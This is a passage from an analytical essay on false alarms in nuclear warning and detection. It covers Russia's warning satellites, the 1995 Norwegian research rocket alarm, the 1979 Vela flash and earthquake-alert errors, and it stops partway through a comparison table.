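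The plan for the geostationary satellite predated the false alarm. The Soviet leadership had approved work on geostationary warning satellites in 1973, and the Soviet Union registered the position at 24 degrees west with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981. Forden and colleagues present the satellite as an apparent response to the alarm. The timing fits, and the alarm may have made the launch more urgent. The satellite was also useful as a back-up, because a single geostationary satellite could keep some watch on the missile fields even if every satellite in a Molniya orbit failed.

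Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. Because the satellites sent their images to the ground for processing, the Soviet Union could build a detailed record of natural backgrounds. US satellites of the time did much of the filtering on board and discarded most of that information.

### Russia's warning satellites in 2025 and 2026

The last Oko satellites and their immediate successors had stopped working by early 2015, and Russia had no warning satellites until it launched the first of a new type, Tundra, that November. It has launched six Tundra satellites, all into Molniya orbits. Podvig's estimates of how many of them work have changed several times.

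| Date of estimate | Tundra satellites thought to be working |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 4 |
| March 2025 | 3 |
| December 2025 | Possibly only 1 |
| January 2026 | Possibly 4 |

The low figure came from tracking data. A satellite in such an orbit drifts, and Oko satellites that stopped correcting their orbits had usually failed. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, reported Podvig's finding that one Tundra satellite had last corrected its orbit in March 2025 and another in July. A third had apparently missed a correction due in November. The space writer Anatoly Zak blamed sanctions and a lack of money for Russia's failure to launch replacements.

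Podvig soon reconsidered. Other observers pointed out that all four of the newer satellites had begun shifting west at about the same time, around September 2025, which looked more like a planned move than four separate failures. The satellites were also still sending radio signals. *Early warning*, a status page on Podvig's website, therefore lists four satellites that may have been operational in January 2026. According to the page, four satellites can probably watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. The site's *Blog archive* shows no further assessment of the satellites from him as of early December 2026.

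The revised estimate depends partly on whether Tundra satellites can look straight down. An Oko satellite had to keep closely to its path to see missiles against space, but a satellite that can detect them against the Earth can drift more. Podvig believes Tundra satellites can do this. Postol argued in 2022 that they can't, because their Molniya orbits imply that they still look past the Earth's edge.

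The orbit alone does not prove this. A satellite high above the northern hemisphere can look down as well as sideways, and Postol himself mentions in his slides US plans to put satellites in Molniya orbits to watch the region around the North Pole. His point about sensors is more substantial. To find a missile against sunlit cloud, a satellite has to divide the scene into areas small enough that the reflected light in each does not hide the missile. Postol estimates that this requires 2,000 to 6,000 detectors in a row.

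Hendrickx found strong indications that Tundra carries an updated version of a Soviet infrared camera, with a cooled sensor that should detect missiles against any background. This supports Podvig's view of what the designers intended. But Hendrickx also cites a 2016 paper from Kometa, the system's main contractor, that described this type of sensor as too insensitive and too low in resolution for modern needs. Tundra was probably built to look down, but nobody has shown publicly how well it does so.

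Podvig does not consider the loss of satellites alarming, because Russia has always relied on them less than the United States has. Its radar network is also in much better condition than it was in the 1990s. But satellites can also reassure leaders that no attack is under way, as Forden believes they did in 1995, and a small constellation does this less well. Barrett describes an imagined case in which only one Russian satellite is in position to see the northern United States. It detects flares that could be missiles, burning gas or sunlight on high clouds, and then debris destroys it. The officers on duty would have to wait for the radars.

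## The Norwegian research rocket, 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, an early warning radar at Olenegorsk, in Russia's far north-west, detected a rocket climbing from the Norwegian coast. Norwegian and US scientists had launched it from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights, which played no part in the alarm that followed. The radar measured the rocket correctly, but the four-stage Black Brant XII resembled the Trident missiles that US submarines carry. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time.

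### The flight and the radar track

The rocket launched at 06:24:48 Universal Time, or 09:24 in Moscow, according to the countdown sheet in Deehr's *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations*, a report by one of the science teams. It was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons, according to Higgins, in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, a newspaper report from the following week. Its last motor burned out after 93 seconds and left it climbing almost vertically. It peaked at 1,453 km, according to the US military's European Command (EUCOM), about 12 minutes after lift-off. The flight lasted about 23 minutes. Press accounts say the rocket fell into the sea off Spitsbergen, while NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)* says it came down on the polar ice.

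The excitement that afternoon came from a false report by the Russian news agency Interfax that Russia had shot down an incoming missile. Interfax published it at 13:46 GMT, about seven hours after the rocket had landed, and corrected it at 14:52. Some writers confuse this news with the alarm itself. McKevitt (2026), in *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'*, wrongly says that radar crews spotted the rocket in the afternoon. EUCOM's statement that the news took a week to come out is also wrong, since Interfax published its report the same day.

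The radar at Olenegorsk is about 730 km from Andøya, and the curve of the Earth hid the rocket until it had climbed a calculated 30 to 40 km, so the radar never detected the first two stages. In a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, the burnt-out third stage coasted into view behind the fourth, at a speed and distance typical of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage moved like a Trident whose second stage was burning, and the nosecone came off at a height and speed similar to a Trident's. They think the radar's computers almost certainly raised an alarm automatically when they found this pattern.

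The rocket resembled a Trident II missile in its motion. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) describes the two as roughly the same size, but the Trident II weighs nearly ten times as much. Norway had launched more than 600 research rockets since 1962, none as large as this one, so the crews had never seen a similar harmless launch from Norway.

The rocket also had enough energy to be dangerous. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded Russia's radar forces, said that on a different path it could have flown 3,500 km, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is actually about 1,850 km from Andøya, well within that range.

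Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff, boasted that three radar stations had tracked the rocket. The stations could confirm that it was real, as US sensors did with the Soviet test missiles of March 1980, but even with more radars, they could not have identified the rocket or what it carried.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, blames the operators' initial assessment. This seems harsh. According to Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the nuclear briefcase, the crew reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, which was accurate. Devyanin said they feared a reprimand for raising a false alarm but also remembered Mathias Rust, the West German teenager who had flown a light aircraft through Soviet air defences to Red Square in 1987. They followed their instructions and passed the report to their superiors.

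### How one rocket could begin an attack

In 1983 Petrov had reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. By that reasoning, a single missile should have been even less convincing as an attack, but Russian planners worried about one kind of attack that might begin with a single missile.

A nuclear explosion at high altitude ionises the upper atmosphere, and the ionised air absorbs and bends radar waves. A radar may then fail to detect warheads on the far side of that air. The explosion can also produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that damages electronics and communications over a wide area. An attacker could use one missile to blind the radars temporarily and send the main attack before they recovered.

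A missile can blind a radar without flying towards Russia, as long as it explodes where the ionised air will lie between the radar and the incoming warheads. The Black Brant was heading north, away from Russia, but Forden and colleagues found that it crossed the path that missiles from the main US Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. According to a 2018 Russian newspaper account, the military dismissed the danger because the rocket was not approaching Russian territory and so could not blind the radars. That reasoning is doubtful, although the officers may well have used it.

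Forden and colleagues cite reports that Russian leaders followed the rocket for roughly ten minutes, until it was near its peak. The blinding scenario may explain why the alert lasted that long. After the last motor stopped, gravity determined the rocket's path, and a radar should have been able to estimate the point of impact within a minute or so. Yeltsin boasted that his forces had done it in less than a minute. But a warhead meant to blind radars would explode long before impact, so a predicted landing in the Arctic would not have ruled one out.

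### The evidence from the satellites

Forden argues that Yeltsin had good evidence that no large attack was under way. Russia still had enough Oko satellites in 1995 to watch the US missile fields around the clock, and they would have detected a mass launch within minutes. Chatham House names two satellites that were covering the fields at the time. Forden concludes that Yeltsin's display must have shown no such launch.

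The timing strengthens this argument. The radars would be blinded only temporarily, so an attacker would want the warheads to pass them during that time. Missiles from US silos take about 15 minutes to come into the radars' view, so in such an attack most of them would probably have been in flight already when the Black Brant appeared.

Forden and colleagues acknowledge that the satellites could not rule out a submarine attack, because they did not reliably cover the oceans. Tridents fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them. Tridents fired from the Pacific, where the radar network had a gap, could have arrived without any warning. Russia has never officially released the details of what the display showed, so Forden is inferring them from the condition of the satellites.

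### Yeltsin's briefcase

A Washington Post article by David Hoffman gives the most detailed account of the alert's path. Senator Pat Roberts placed the article in the Congressional Record in *NATO Expansion* (1998). A duty general received the radar report on a special terminal and sent it into the command network. This set off an alert on the briefcases of Yeltsin, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and Kolesnikov. The three men then talked by telephone and followed the rocket on their screens.

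The briefcase, called the Cheget, displays warning information and lets the president send permission to the General Staff, which issues the actual launch orders. Bruce Blair said in a Frontline interview that this permission is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a strike. Activating the briefcases opened an emergency conference with the president. None of the US alarms of 1979 and 1980 had led to such a conference.

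Some people doubt that this happened on the day of the launch. Podvig told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), which collects Western and Russian accounts, that the alarm was very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He thinks it probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning army, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. But he had earlier written in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2004) that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command.

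Yeltsin had a motive for publicity. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and he complained that the media kept calling the army weak. Two days after the launch, the newspaper Kommersant wrote that Moscow needed a propaganda counter-offensive and that the rocket "came in quite handy". The warning officers had a motive too. According to a 1997 article in Izvestia, missile defence might have been put under the Strategic Missile Forces under a proposal at the time, and the alarm gave the officers a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were.

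These motives explain the boasting but are not evidence that anyone staged the event. Several people who consider the alarm harmless accept that it reached the president's briefcase. Dvorkin said in Frontline's *how close did we come?* that the information went to the president. General Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, said there that the Russian duty officer followed a checklist that included notifying the president. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote that the system was activated automatically up to the briefcase. None of them was trying to make the event sound dangerous, though they may have relied on the same official story. The briefcases probably received an alert that morning, but it is much less certain that Yeltsin joined a discussion while the rocket was still in flight.

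### Near miss or orderly check?

The accounts differ widely on how long the uncertainty lasted and what it did to Russian forces.

| Account | Time until officers dismissed the threat | Effect on Russian forces |
|---|---|---|
| Habiger | Tens of seconds | None |
| Sokov | A matter of minutes | Alert reportedly did not reach launch crews |
| Blair | Perhaps eight minutes | Some orders to raise combat readiness |
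| Forden and colleagues | About ten minutes | Unknown |
| EUCOM | "Quickly" | Submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation |

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". The Jamestown Foundation repeated reports that Yeltsin was about to authorise a strike, and wrote that the matter ended only when the rocket hit the sea. Joseph Cirincione, a US arms-control expert, wrote in 2013 that "we believe" senior officers told Yeltsin he had to launch. Nothing in the accounts of Dvorkin, Sokov or Habiger supports this. Another widely seen version, a minute-by-minute "timeline for a catastrophe", accompanied Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel's *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997). The article labels it an extrapolation from the events, so it is not evidence of what happened.

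Blair argued that Russia's procedures allowed ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide, and that confusion may have used up eight of them. But he also pointed out that Russia did not move its mobile missiles out of their garages or load warheads onto its bombers, steps he would have expected if its leaders had believed that Moscow was under attack.

Westerners and Russians each disagreed among themselves about how dangerous the incident was. Ashton Carter, a former US defence official, thought it less dangerous than many had inferred. The Russian military newspaper Krasnaya zvezda wrote in 2014 that the launch had put the world at risk of a nuclear exchange, and added with satisfaction that the episode had restored trust in the armed forces. A dramatic story could serve Russian pride as well as Western warnings. Russians who knew the command system from inside were generally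 calmer. Dvorkin saw no danger, "none at all", because no president would launch on a report of one missile. Podvig gave the incident three out of ten for seriousness and said his contacts who knew the system were confident it was not serious.

Their assessment is more convincing for that morning, because there was only one missile, relations with the United States were fairly good, and Russian procedures normally called for waiting for explosions. Blair replied that the risk could have been very high in a different setting, such as an international crisis. Podvig gave this some support in a 2004 paper, where he argued that launch on warning, which the Soviet military did not rely on in peacetime, could become its main option in a serious crisis, when an attack already seemed more likely. On that view, the same rocket might have been much more dangerous in 1983.

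### The lost notice

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries, including Russia, to notify them of the launch. The letter gave the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window of 15 January to 10 February. Kolbjørn Adolfsen, who ran the rocket range, gave the date of the notice as 14 December, which may be when the range asked the ministry to send it. Norway also sent a notice to airmen through the international aviation network. On the day of the launch, it radioed the details to shipping and gave them to regional air traffic control. A Russian scientist was visiting the range at the time.

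Nobody has shown publicly where the information was lost. Roberts told the Senate that the letter "got lost in the mail", but Hoffman reported that it got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, and Chatham House cites a claim that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the General Staff. Habiger said that neither the diplomatic letter nor the aviation notice reached Russia's national command centre.

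Norway's notices went to diplomats, pilots and sailors, and someone in Russia had to forward them to the radar crews. This had worked for earlier launches. The letter to diplomats gave a launch window of almost four weeks, because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions. A radar crew that had received the letter would have known to expect a research rocket, but would still have needed the exact time from the notices to pilots or sailors.

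No treaty covered the launch. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but the agreement did not apply to scientific rockets. The two countries also had permanent centres for exchanging these notifications. Russia and Norway had no such arrangement, and Chatham House reports that they still had none when it published its study. EUCOM says that Russia and the United States redesigned their notification procedures after the alarm.

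In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced a more ambitious plan to share early warning data. US and Russian officers would sit in the same room in Moscow, each with displays from their own country's system, and could see each other's screens. The two countries tried a version of this over the New Year's weekend of 2000, when they feared computer failures from the date change. In June 2000 Clinton and Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, agreed to set up a permanent version in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center, but the center never went into operation.

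Podvig thought that such cooperation would probably have helped to clear up the 1995 alarm, but might not work in a serious crisis, when each side would doubt the other's data. Forden was more dismissive. US defence officials had admitted to him that in 1995 the centre would only have made it easier to pass on the launch notice, and he argued that Russia would never trust the United States to report its own attack. He wanted instead to strengthen Russia's confidence in its own sensors, for example by paying about $200 million to launch seven warning satellites that Russia had built but left on the ground.

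Podvig opposed repairing the Russian system for this purpose. He argued that officers who know their sensors are poor will question an alarm, and that repairs would make the system more complex and encourage officers to rely on it. But if Forden is right about the satellites in 1995, working sensors also gave Russian leaders a reason to dismiss the alarm. Better notification would be cheaper than new satellites and would directly address the failure in January 1995. Officers would still need to check a rocket's track, because a state planning a surprise attack could announce a research launch as cover.

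## False alarms in nuclear-test detection and earthquake warning

In the missile alarms of 1960, 1967 and 1983, natural signals looked like hostile acts. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a man-made event as natural. That may have happened after 22 September 1979, when a US satellite recorded what looked like a secret nuclear test.

### The double flash of 1979

The satellite, Vela 6911, belonged to a fleet that the United States launched between 1963 and 1970 to detect nuclear explosions above ground, which a 1963 treaty had banned. It was about 110,000 km up when its two light sensors, called bhangmeters, recorded two pulses of light at 00:53 Universal Time. The source could have been anywhere in an area about 3,000 miles across that included parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, southern Africa and Antarctica. According to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006),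 Vela satellites had recorded 41 such double flashes before, and later data had confirmed that each came from a nuclear explosion.

Wright and De Geer explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017) why a nuclear explosion in the air gives off two pulses of light. The bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, and a glowing fireball expands behind a shock front. The light brightens at first because the glowing surface grows. It then dims because the shock front cools while still opaque, hiding the hotter gas inside. As the front cools further, it becomes transparent, and light from the interior makes the fireball brighten again. The second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99% of the energy.

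The timing of the light's minimum and second peak depends on the size of the explosion. On 22 September the minimum came after 5 milliseconds and the second peak after 53, which suggests a small explosion of one or two kilotons.

### Why the panel suspected a meteoroid

Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT, to examine the signal. Richard Muller, the youngest member, recalled that after the first briefings they all believed it was a nuclear test. They changed their minds largely because the two bhangmeters gave different readings.

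One bhangmeter was more sensitive than the other, so their readings were never equal. But two sensors 30 cm apart have practically the same view of a distant explosion, so each reading on one should always correspond to a particular reading on the other. The panel plotted the two sets of readings against each other and compared the result with 12 earlier explosions. The readings fit the earlier pattern during the first pulse but diverged from it during the second, which suggested a source close to the satellite, where a small object could look different to each sensor.

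The panel also knew of about a hundred unexplained signals from Vela satellites, which analysts called the "zoo". The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. One or a few fast particles would have caused the short first pulse, and a slower cloud of debris would have caused the long second one.

Other evidence of a test was weak. Two Defense Support Program satellites with overlapping views recorded nothing, though cloud could have hidden the flash from them. Aircraft searching for fallout found none. The panel concluded in May 1980 that the signal was "probably not" from a nuclear explosion but did not rule one out.

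In *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, a memo to the director of the CIA, Press (1980) took some comfort that the system, if it had failed, had "failed safe" by giving a false alarm instead of missing an explosion. He advised the agencies to keep their detection thresholds low enough to get occasional false alarms. This was good advice for monitoring tests, because analysts had months to examine a doubtful signal. But his comfort depended on the panel being right. If the flash was a nuclear explosion, the satellite had worked and the panel had mistaken a correct detection for a false alarm.

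### Problems with the meteoroid explanation

The panel never published a model of how debris could produce the signal, and the satellite's shape makes such a model difficult to construct. Vela 6911 had 26 sides, 24 of them covered by solar panels. Only a hit on one of the six panels next to the sensors could have thrown debris promptly into their view. In laboratory tests, impacts on brittle material such as solar panels throw most of the debris straight out from the surface, which on this satellite would have been away from the sensors' line of sight. The rest is hundreds or thousands of small particles, and there is no obvious reason they would form two separate pulses.

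The zoo signals were also a poor match for the September flash. Muller recalled learning that double pulses were common, but De Geer cited a Los Alamos report of only one earlier non-nuclear example. Two US government laboratories later fired tiny particles at bhangmeter sunshades and parts, producing flashes that peaked within tens of microseconds, as many zoo signals do. Small meteoroids therefore probably caused much of the zoo, although it is unclear how one impact could have triggered both sensors. The September flash rose considerably more slowly than the laboratory flashes and many zoo signals.

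One of Wright and De Geer's arguments is weaker than they suggest. Of 83 zoo signals collected over 22.8 years of sensor operation, about 39 were fainter than a cut-off set at roughly three times the brightness of the September flash, and three lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If the two properties are independent, the chance that a zoo signal has both is:

39/83 × 3/83 = 0.017

Wright and De Geer write that such a signal might occur once in 5,000 events, or almost 1,400 sensor-years. But a probability of 0.017 means about once in 59 events, or 16 sensor-years. Their case does not depend on this figure, because the flash also had a nuclear-like first pulse and consistent timing. No known zoo signal had both, though two unusual properties alone would not make the flash extraordinary.

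Their best argument is that an early drift in the background signal could have caused the mismatch by distorting the second pulse while leaving the first intact. Once a bhangmeter triggered, it stopped correcting for background light, so changes in the background affected the later part of every record. The panel cut off its 12 comparison records where this drift began, normally after about 100 milliseconds. In tests of Vela 6911 after the September flash, it sometimes began after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2.

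From July 1972 until March 1978, Vela 6911 lost the second half of its bhangmeter records to a memory fault. The only confirmed explosion it detected between March 1978 and the panel's work was too weak to trigger the less sensitive sensor. The panel therefore had no recent explosion to check against, and was comparing an ageing satellite with its performance at least seven years earlier. It considered background light as an explanation but gave little reason for dismissing it.

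### Sound and fallout

The other evidence came from underwater sound and from sheep. At Press's request, the Naval Research Laboratory searched recordings from hydrophones, or underwater microphones. Low-frequency sound can cross an ocean in a deep layer that traps it, and it reflects off continental shelves. Analysts can locate the source by comparing when the sound arrives at several hydrophones.

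In *The VELA Incident*, Berman (2019), who was the laboratory's research director at the time of the incident, recalls sound signals that his team traced to the Prince Edward Islands, South African territory in the southern Indian Ocean. He says every sensor with a clear path detected the sound and those behind undersea ridges did not. The team thought the evidence made a test more likely than not but did not prove it beyond doubt. Berman believed Ruina's panel did not understand how sound travels under water.

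Berman's memory is not reliable on every point. He recalls as a "smoking gun" that the flash came ten minutes before sunrise on the islands' highest peak, to within a second, and that US and Soviet testers had preferred that moment. But *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (Garwin, 2019) reproduces a passage from De Geer and Wright's work that puts sunrise at the islands 2 hours and 24 minutes after the flash. Sunrise on a peak that high would come only about five minutes earlier than at the shore, so the timing is no evidence for a test. This does not affect the sound recordings.

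Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, at first gave odds of two to one in favour of a nuclear explosion. He changed his mind while serving on the panel, and in 2019 he still thought odds of four to one against were reasonable. But he never saw the laboratory's 300-page report, which arrived after the panel had finished its own. He wrote that he "might well" accept that there had been a nuclear explosion if he could study the data, but that he could not accept it from a description.

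The fallout evidence is public. In a companion paper, De Geer and Wright (2018) re-examined measurements of iodine-131 in the thyroid glands of Australian sheep. Nuclear fission produces this isotope, and half of it decays every eight days, so it could not have been left over from tests years earlier. According to the NZ Herald, the sheep had grazed where rain fell four days after the flash, in the path that a cloud from the islands might have taken. The amounts were tiny but clearly above the instrument's background. Reactors and hospitals can also release iodine-131, so the match in time and place is stronger evidence than its presence alone.

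A later study, *On the Effects of a Nuclear Explosion on Stratospheric Ozone* (2022), reports a trace of the shock wave in satellite ozone data taken nearly 17 minutes after the flash. It assumes the flash was a nuclear test, so it is weaker support for that conclusion than a search that could equally have found evidence against it.

Politics complicated the dispute, because Israel and South Africa were the main suspects and proof of a test would have forced Washington to respond. Martin's 1980 State Department memo, *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979*, reports that an official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the panel's report a whitewash. Garwin and Muller firmly deny any pressure. *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr's account of a 2019 conference of former officials and scientists, includes a recollection from Jerry Mullins,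 a former weapons-laboratory analyst. Mullins remembered Ruina saying in 1985 that both a meteoroid and a bomb had seemed unlikely. When Mullins asked why the panel had not assigned probabilities that added up to one, Ruina replied that his job was to see whether there was any explanation other than a nuclear explosion.

Searching for alternative explanations is useful, but it does not establish which one is most likely. The panel's critics also sometimes judged one explanation without weighing it against the others. The Defense Intelligence Agency calculated a chance of less than one in a hundred billion that a single meteoroid had caused the signal, but that figure means little unless it is compared with the chance of a secret test that left so little other evidence.

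Based on the public evidence, a nuclear test is more likely than a meteoroid. The light closely matches that of an explosion, an ageing sensor could explain the mismatch, and nobody has shown how debris would produce both pulses. The question remains open. The laboratory's report was still secret when Cohen and Burr wrote, and neither Israel nor South Africa has acknowledged a test.

Harmless explanations for missile alarms need testing too. After the Moon alarm of 1960, engineers could predict the delay of the Moon's echo and remove the echo by changing the radar's frequency. The meteoroid explanation never passed a comparable test.

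### Meteors that explode in the air

Large meteors can release as much energy as a nuclear weapon. On 6 June 2002, one exploded over the Mediterranean between Greece and Libya with energy comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb. US early warning satellites detected the flash.

A satellite can distinguish such an airburst from a nuclear explosion mainly by how the light changes over time. A meteor usually brightens over a large fraction of a second or longer, often with irregular flares as it breaks up. A nuclear explosion instead produces a pulse that ends within milliseconds, followed by a much longer one. Wright and De Geer write that natural events may imitate either the brightness or the timing of a nuclear flash, but not both, and they rule out a meteor in the atmosphere as the cause of the 1979 signal. A nuclear explosion also emits gamma rays and neutrons, which a meteor does not.

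Infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear, provides a second check. It can travel thousands of kilometres, and analysts can estimate an explosion's location and size from the direction, arrival time and dominant period of the waves at several stations. A meteor releases energy along its path, so its source may be more spread out, but at long range its waves can look much like those from a bomb. Infrasound is therefore better for confirming the location and energy of an explosion than for proving its cause. It is also slow, taking nearly an hour to cover 1,000 km, which is longer than a land-based missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States.

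The 2002 meteor became well known because India and Pakistan were close to war at the time. Simon Worden, a US Air Force general, asked Congress to imagine the same explosion over one of those countries. He said neither had sensors able to tell a meteor from a nuclear explosion, and feared that panic could have started a nuclear exchange.

This warning described what might have happened. The meteor exploded over the sea, far from both countries, and there is no good evidence that either government mistook it for an attack. A much larger airburst over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 released roughly 500 kilotons of energy over a nuclear-armed state, but it is not known to have caused a nuclear alert. This offers some reassurance about peacetime, but less about a crisis in a country with few sensors.

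*Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks essay by a naval officer and a US Energy Department scientist, describes the opposite danger, that an attacker might persuade US operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was only a meteor, since people already look for harmless explanations of events they think improbable. The essay gives no example of anyone trying this, but the long argument over the 1979 flash suggests that such a doubt could last well beyond the minutes available to respond to an attack.

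### Two earthquakes that became one

Earthquake warning offers far more opportunities to learn from mistakes than nuclear-test detection does. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves (P waves), followed by slower, more damaging ones. Seismometers near the source detect the P waves, a computer estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and an electronic alert can reach people farther away before the strong shaking does. The computer has only seconds of data, so it must often report its estimates while they are still uncertain.

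At 11:02 a.m. on 5 January 2018, millions of people in and around Tokyo received an alert to prepare for strong shaking that never came. A magnitude 4.4 earthquake had struck off Ibaraki, north-east of the capital. At almost the same moment, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake struck Toyama, about 350 km away (Free Malaysia Today, *Two minor quakes ‘wrongly trigger’ Japan’s alert system*, 2018). The Japan Meteorological Agency said its system had processed the two as a single event and estimated a magnitude of 6.4 (The Japan Times, 2018).

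The size of the error is less strange than it looks. A seismometer measures the strength of the shaking where it stands, and shaking weakens with distance. To find the magnitude, the computer has to correct for how far away it thinks the source is. One formula long used in Japan is, in outline:

magnitude = log₁₀(ground movement) + 1.73 × log₁₀(distance) + a constant

Suppose a seismometer stands 20 km from the Toyama earthquake, but the computer attributes the shaking to the source off Ibaraki, 350 km away. The distance term rises by 1.73 × log₁₀(350/20), or a little over 2, so the magnitude 3.9 earthquake looks like one of about magnitude 6. The agency's real-time method is more complicated, but this kind of error would explain how the system mistook two small earthquakes for a large one.

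Misplacing a single earthquake can also cause a false alarm. In July 2020, Japan's warning system misplaced an earthquake by about 450 km and overestimated its magnitude, according to BloombergQuint's *‘Overstated Magnitude’ Caused Quake Alert That Set Tokyo on Edge*. The alert went to Tokyo and 14 other prefectures and stopped trains. Seven years earlier, the Japan Meteorological Agency had blamed "electronic noise" for another false alarm, according to Mogg in Digital Trends.

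| Alert | What happened | Estimated magnitude | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, August 2013 | No major earthquake | 7.8 | Electronic noise |
| Japan, January 2018 | Earthquakes of 4.4 and 3.9 | 6.4 | Two events combined |
| Japan, July 2020 | Earthquake of 5.8 | 7.3 | Wrong location |
| Nevada, December 2025 | No earthquake | 5.9 | Several faults together |

In 2018 the sensors detected two real earthquakes, but the software grouped their signals incorrectly. More seismometers would not necessarily have helped, because each would have confirmed that the ground was moving. The Japan Meteorological Agency promised to investigate and improve the system, but this weakness is hard to remove. The agency lists nearly simultaneous earthquakes among the system's known limits, along with noise from accidents, lightning or faulty equipment when only one seismometer is reporting.

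### The Nevada earthquake that never happened

The US system, ShakeAlert, covers the West Coast. Shortly after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Dayton, Nevada, east of Carson City, but no earthquake had occurred. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, received phone alerts telling them to drop and take cover, according to Reuters' *Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* (2025). The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs ShakeAlert, removed the report from its website. One of its geophysicists said this was probably the first time the agency had issued an entirely false earthquake report.

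According to Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, ShakeAlert's chief scientist said that the data seemed to come from five sensors in the area and that an algorithm error might be to blame. USGS's first technical analysis, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), attributed the alert to "a combination of issues", beginning with the data from those five seismometers. This points to an interaction between faults more than to a single bad sensor or line of code, so fixing only one fault may leave the others to contribute to another false alert.

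Agreement among five seismometers doesn't rule out a false alarm, because a shared cause, such as common equipment or software, can give a computer bad data from all five at once. USGS also sent the alert through the federal government's emergency messages, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems. Someone who received it by two routes might have believed it more, though both alerts contained the same mistake. The false missile warnings of June 1980 spread in a similar way, from faulty equipment at NORAD to command posts elsewhere.

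### A machine-learning filter for seismic noise

Machine learning can help with one part of this problem, telling an earthquake from noise at a single station. In *Machine Learning Seismic Wave Discrimination* (2018), Li, Meier and colleagues trained a neural network on 300,000 recordings of P waves from southern California and Japan. The network learned to distinguish these recordings from artificial ones that a second network produced. They then used the features it had learned to train a classifier on about 700,000 recordings of earthquakes and noise.

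The classifier recognised 99.2% of the earthquake waves and mistook 1.6% of the noise for earthquakes. Those are excellent results for one station, but their practical value depends on how common earthquakes are relative to noise. If a station records 1,000 bursts of noise for every real earthquake, the classifier will raise about 16 false alarms for each true one.

If stations' errors were independent, requiring three stations to agree would cut false alarms to about four per million bursts of noise, but it would triple missed detections to about 2.4%. Errors are not independent when stations share a technical fault, as the Nevada sensors may have. A classifier that judges each waveform separately would not have prevented the 2018 alert in Japan, because both earthquakes were real.

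### What carries over to missile warning

The Japanese case offers the most direct lesson because a missile warning system also has to decide which detections belong to the same object. A coincidence of harmless events can mislead it even if every sensor works. US officers would have faced such a coincidence in 1980 if the chip at NORAD had failed during the Soviet missile tests. Engineers can test for such combinations by feeding a system two recorded events at once, but they have to think of the combination first.

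Error rates from earthquake warning do not apply to missile warning. After an earthquake alert, people find out within a minute or so whether the ground shakes, and scientists can later compare the alert with thousands of recordings. Developers therefore have real examples of false alarms and missed earthquakes, and can tell whether a change has helped. Missile warning crews have many real launches to learn from but no nuclear attack, which also limits the training data for any machine-learning system meant to recognise one.

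The consequences of errors differ even more. A false earthquake alert frightens people and stops trains, while a missed earthquake can kill people, so accepting a fair number of false alarms makes sense. Too many would still weaken public trust, but it could recover if the system worked well in the next real earthquake. By contrast, a leader who orders a nuclear launch because of a false alarm cannot cancel the launch.

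Requiring several sensors to agree reduces false alarms but also makes a system miss more real explosions. *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes a "silent sensor syndrome" in nuclear detonation detection, in which software holds back a report until several sensors have confirmed it. If three independent sensors each detect 90% of explosions, at least one will detect 99.9% of them, but all three will detect the same explosion only 73% of the time. A rule requiring confirmation from a second satellite would have suppressed the report of the 1979 flash.

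Nuclear detonation sensors also need different settings for different uses. Press could accept occasional false alarms because his analysts were looking for secret tests and had time to investigate. A country that waits for explosions before it retaliates, as the Soviet Union normally planned to do in 1983, relies on its sensors to confirm an attack. If its leaders already believed a false missile warning and then mistook a meteor for a nuclear explosion, they could lose their last reason to wait.

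## What the cases have in common and what testing can show

The table compares the eight missile alarms from 1960 to 1995.

| Trigger | Kind of cause | Age of the system | What exposed the error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon, 1960 | Natural | Days | No impact predictions | Regular changes of radar frequency |
| Solar radio burst, 1967 | Natural | About seven years | Reports from solar observatories | More solar monitoring |
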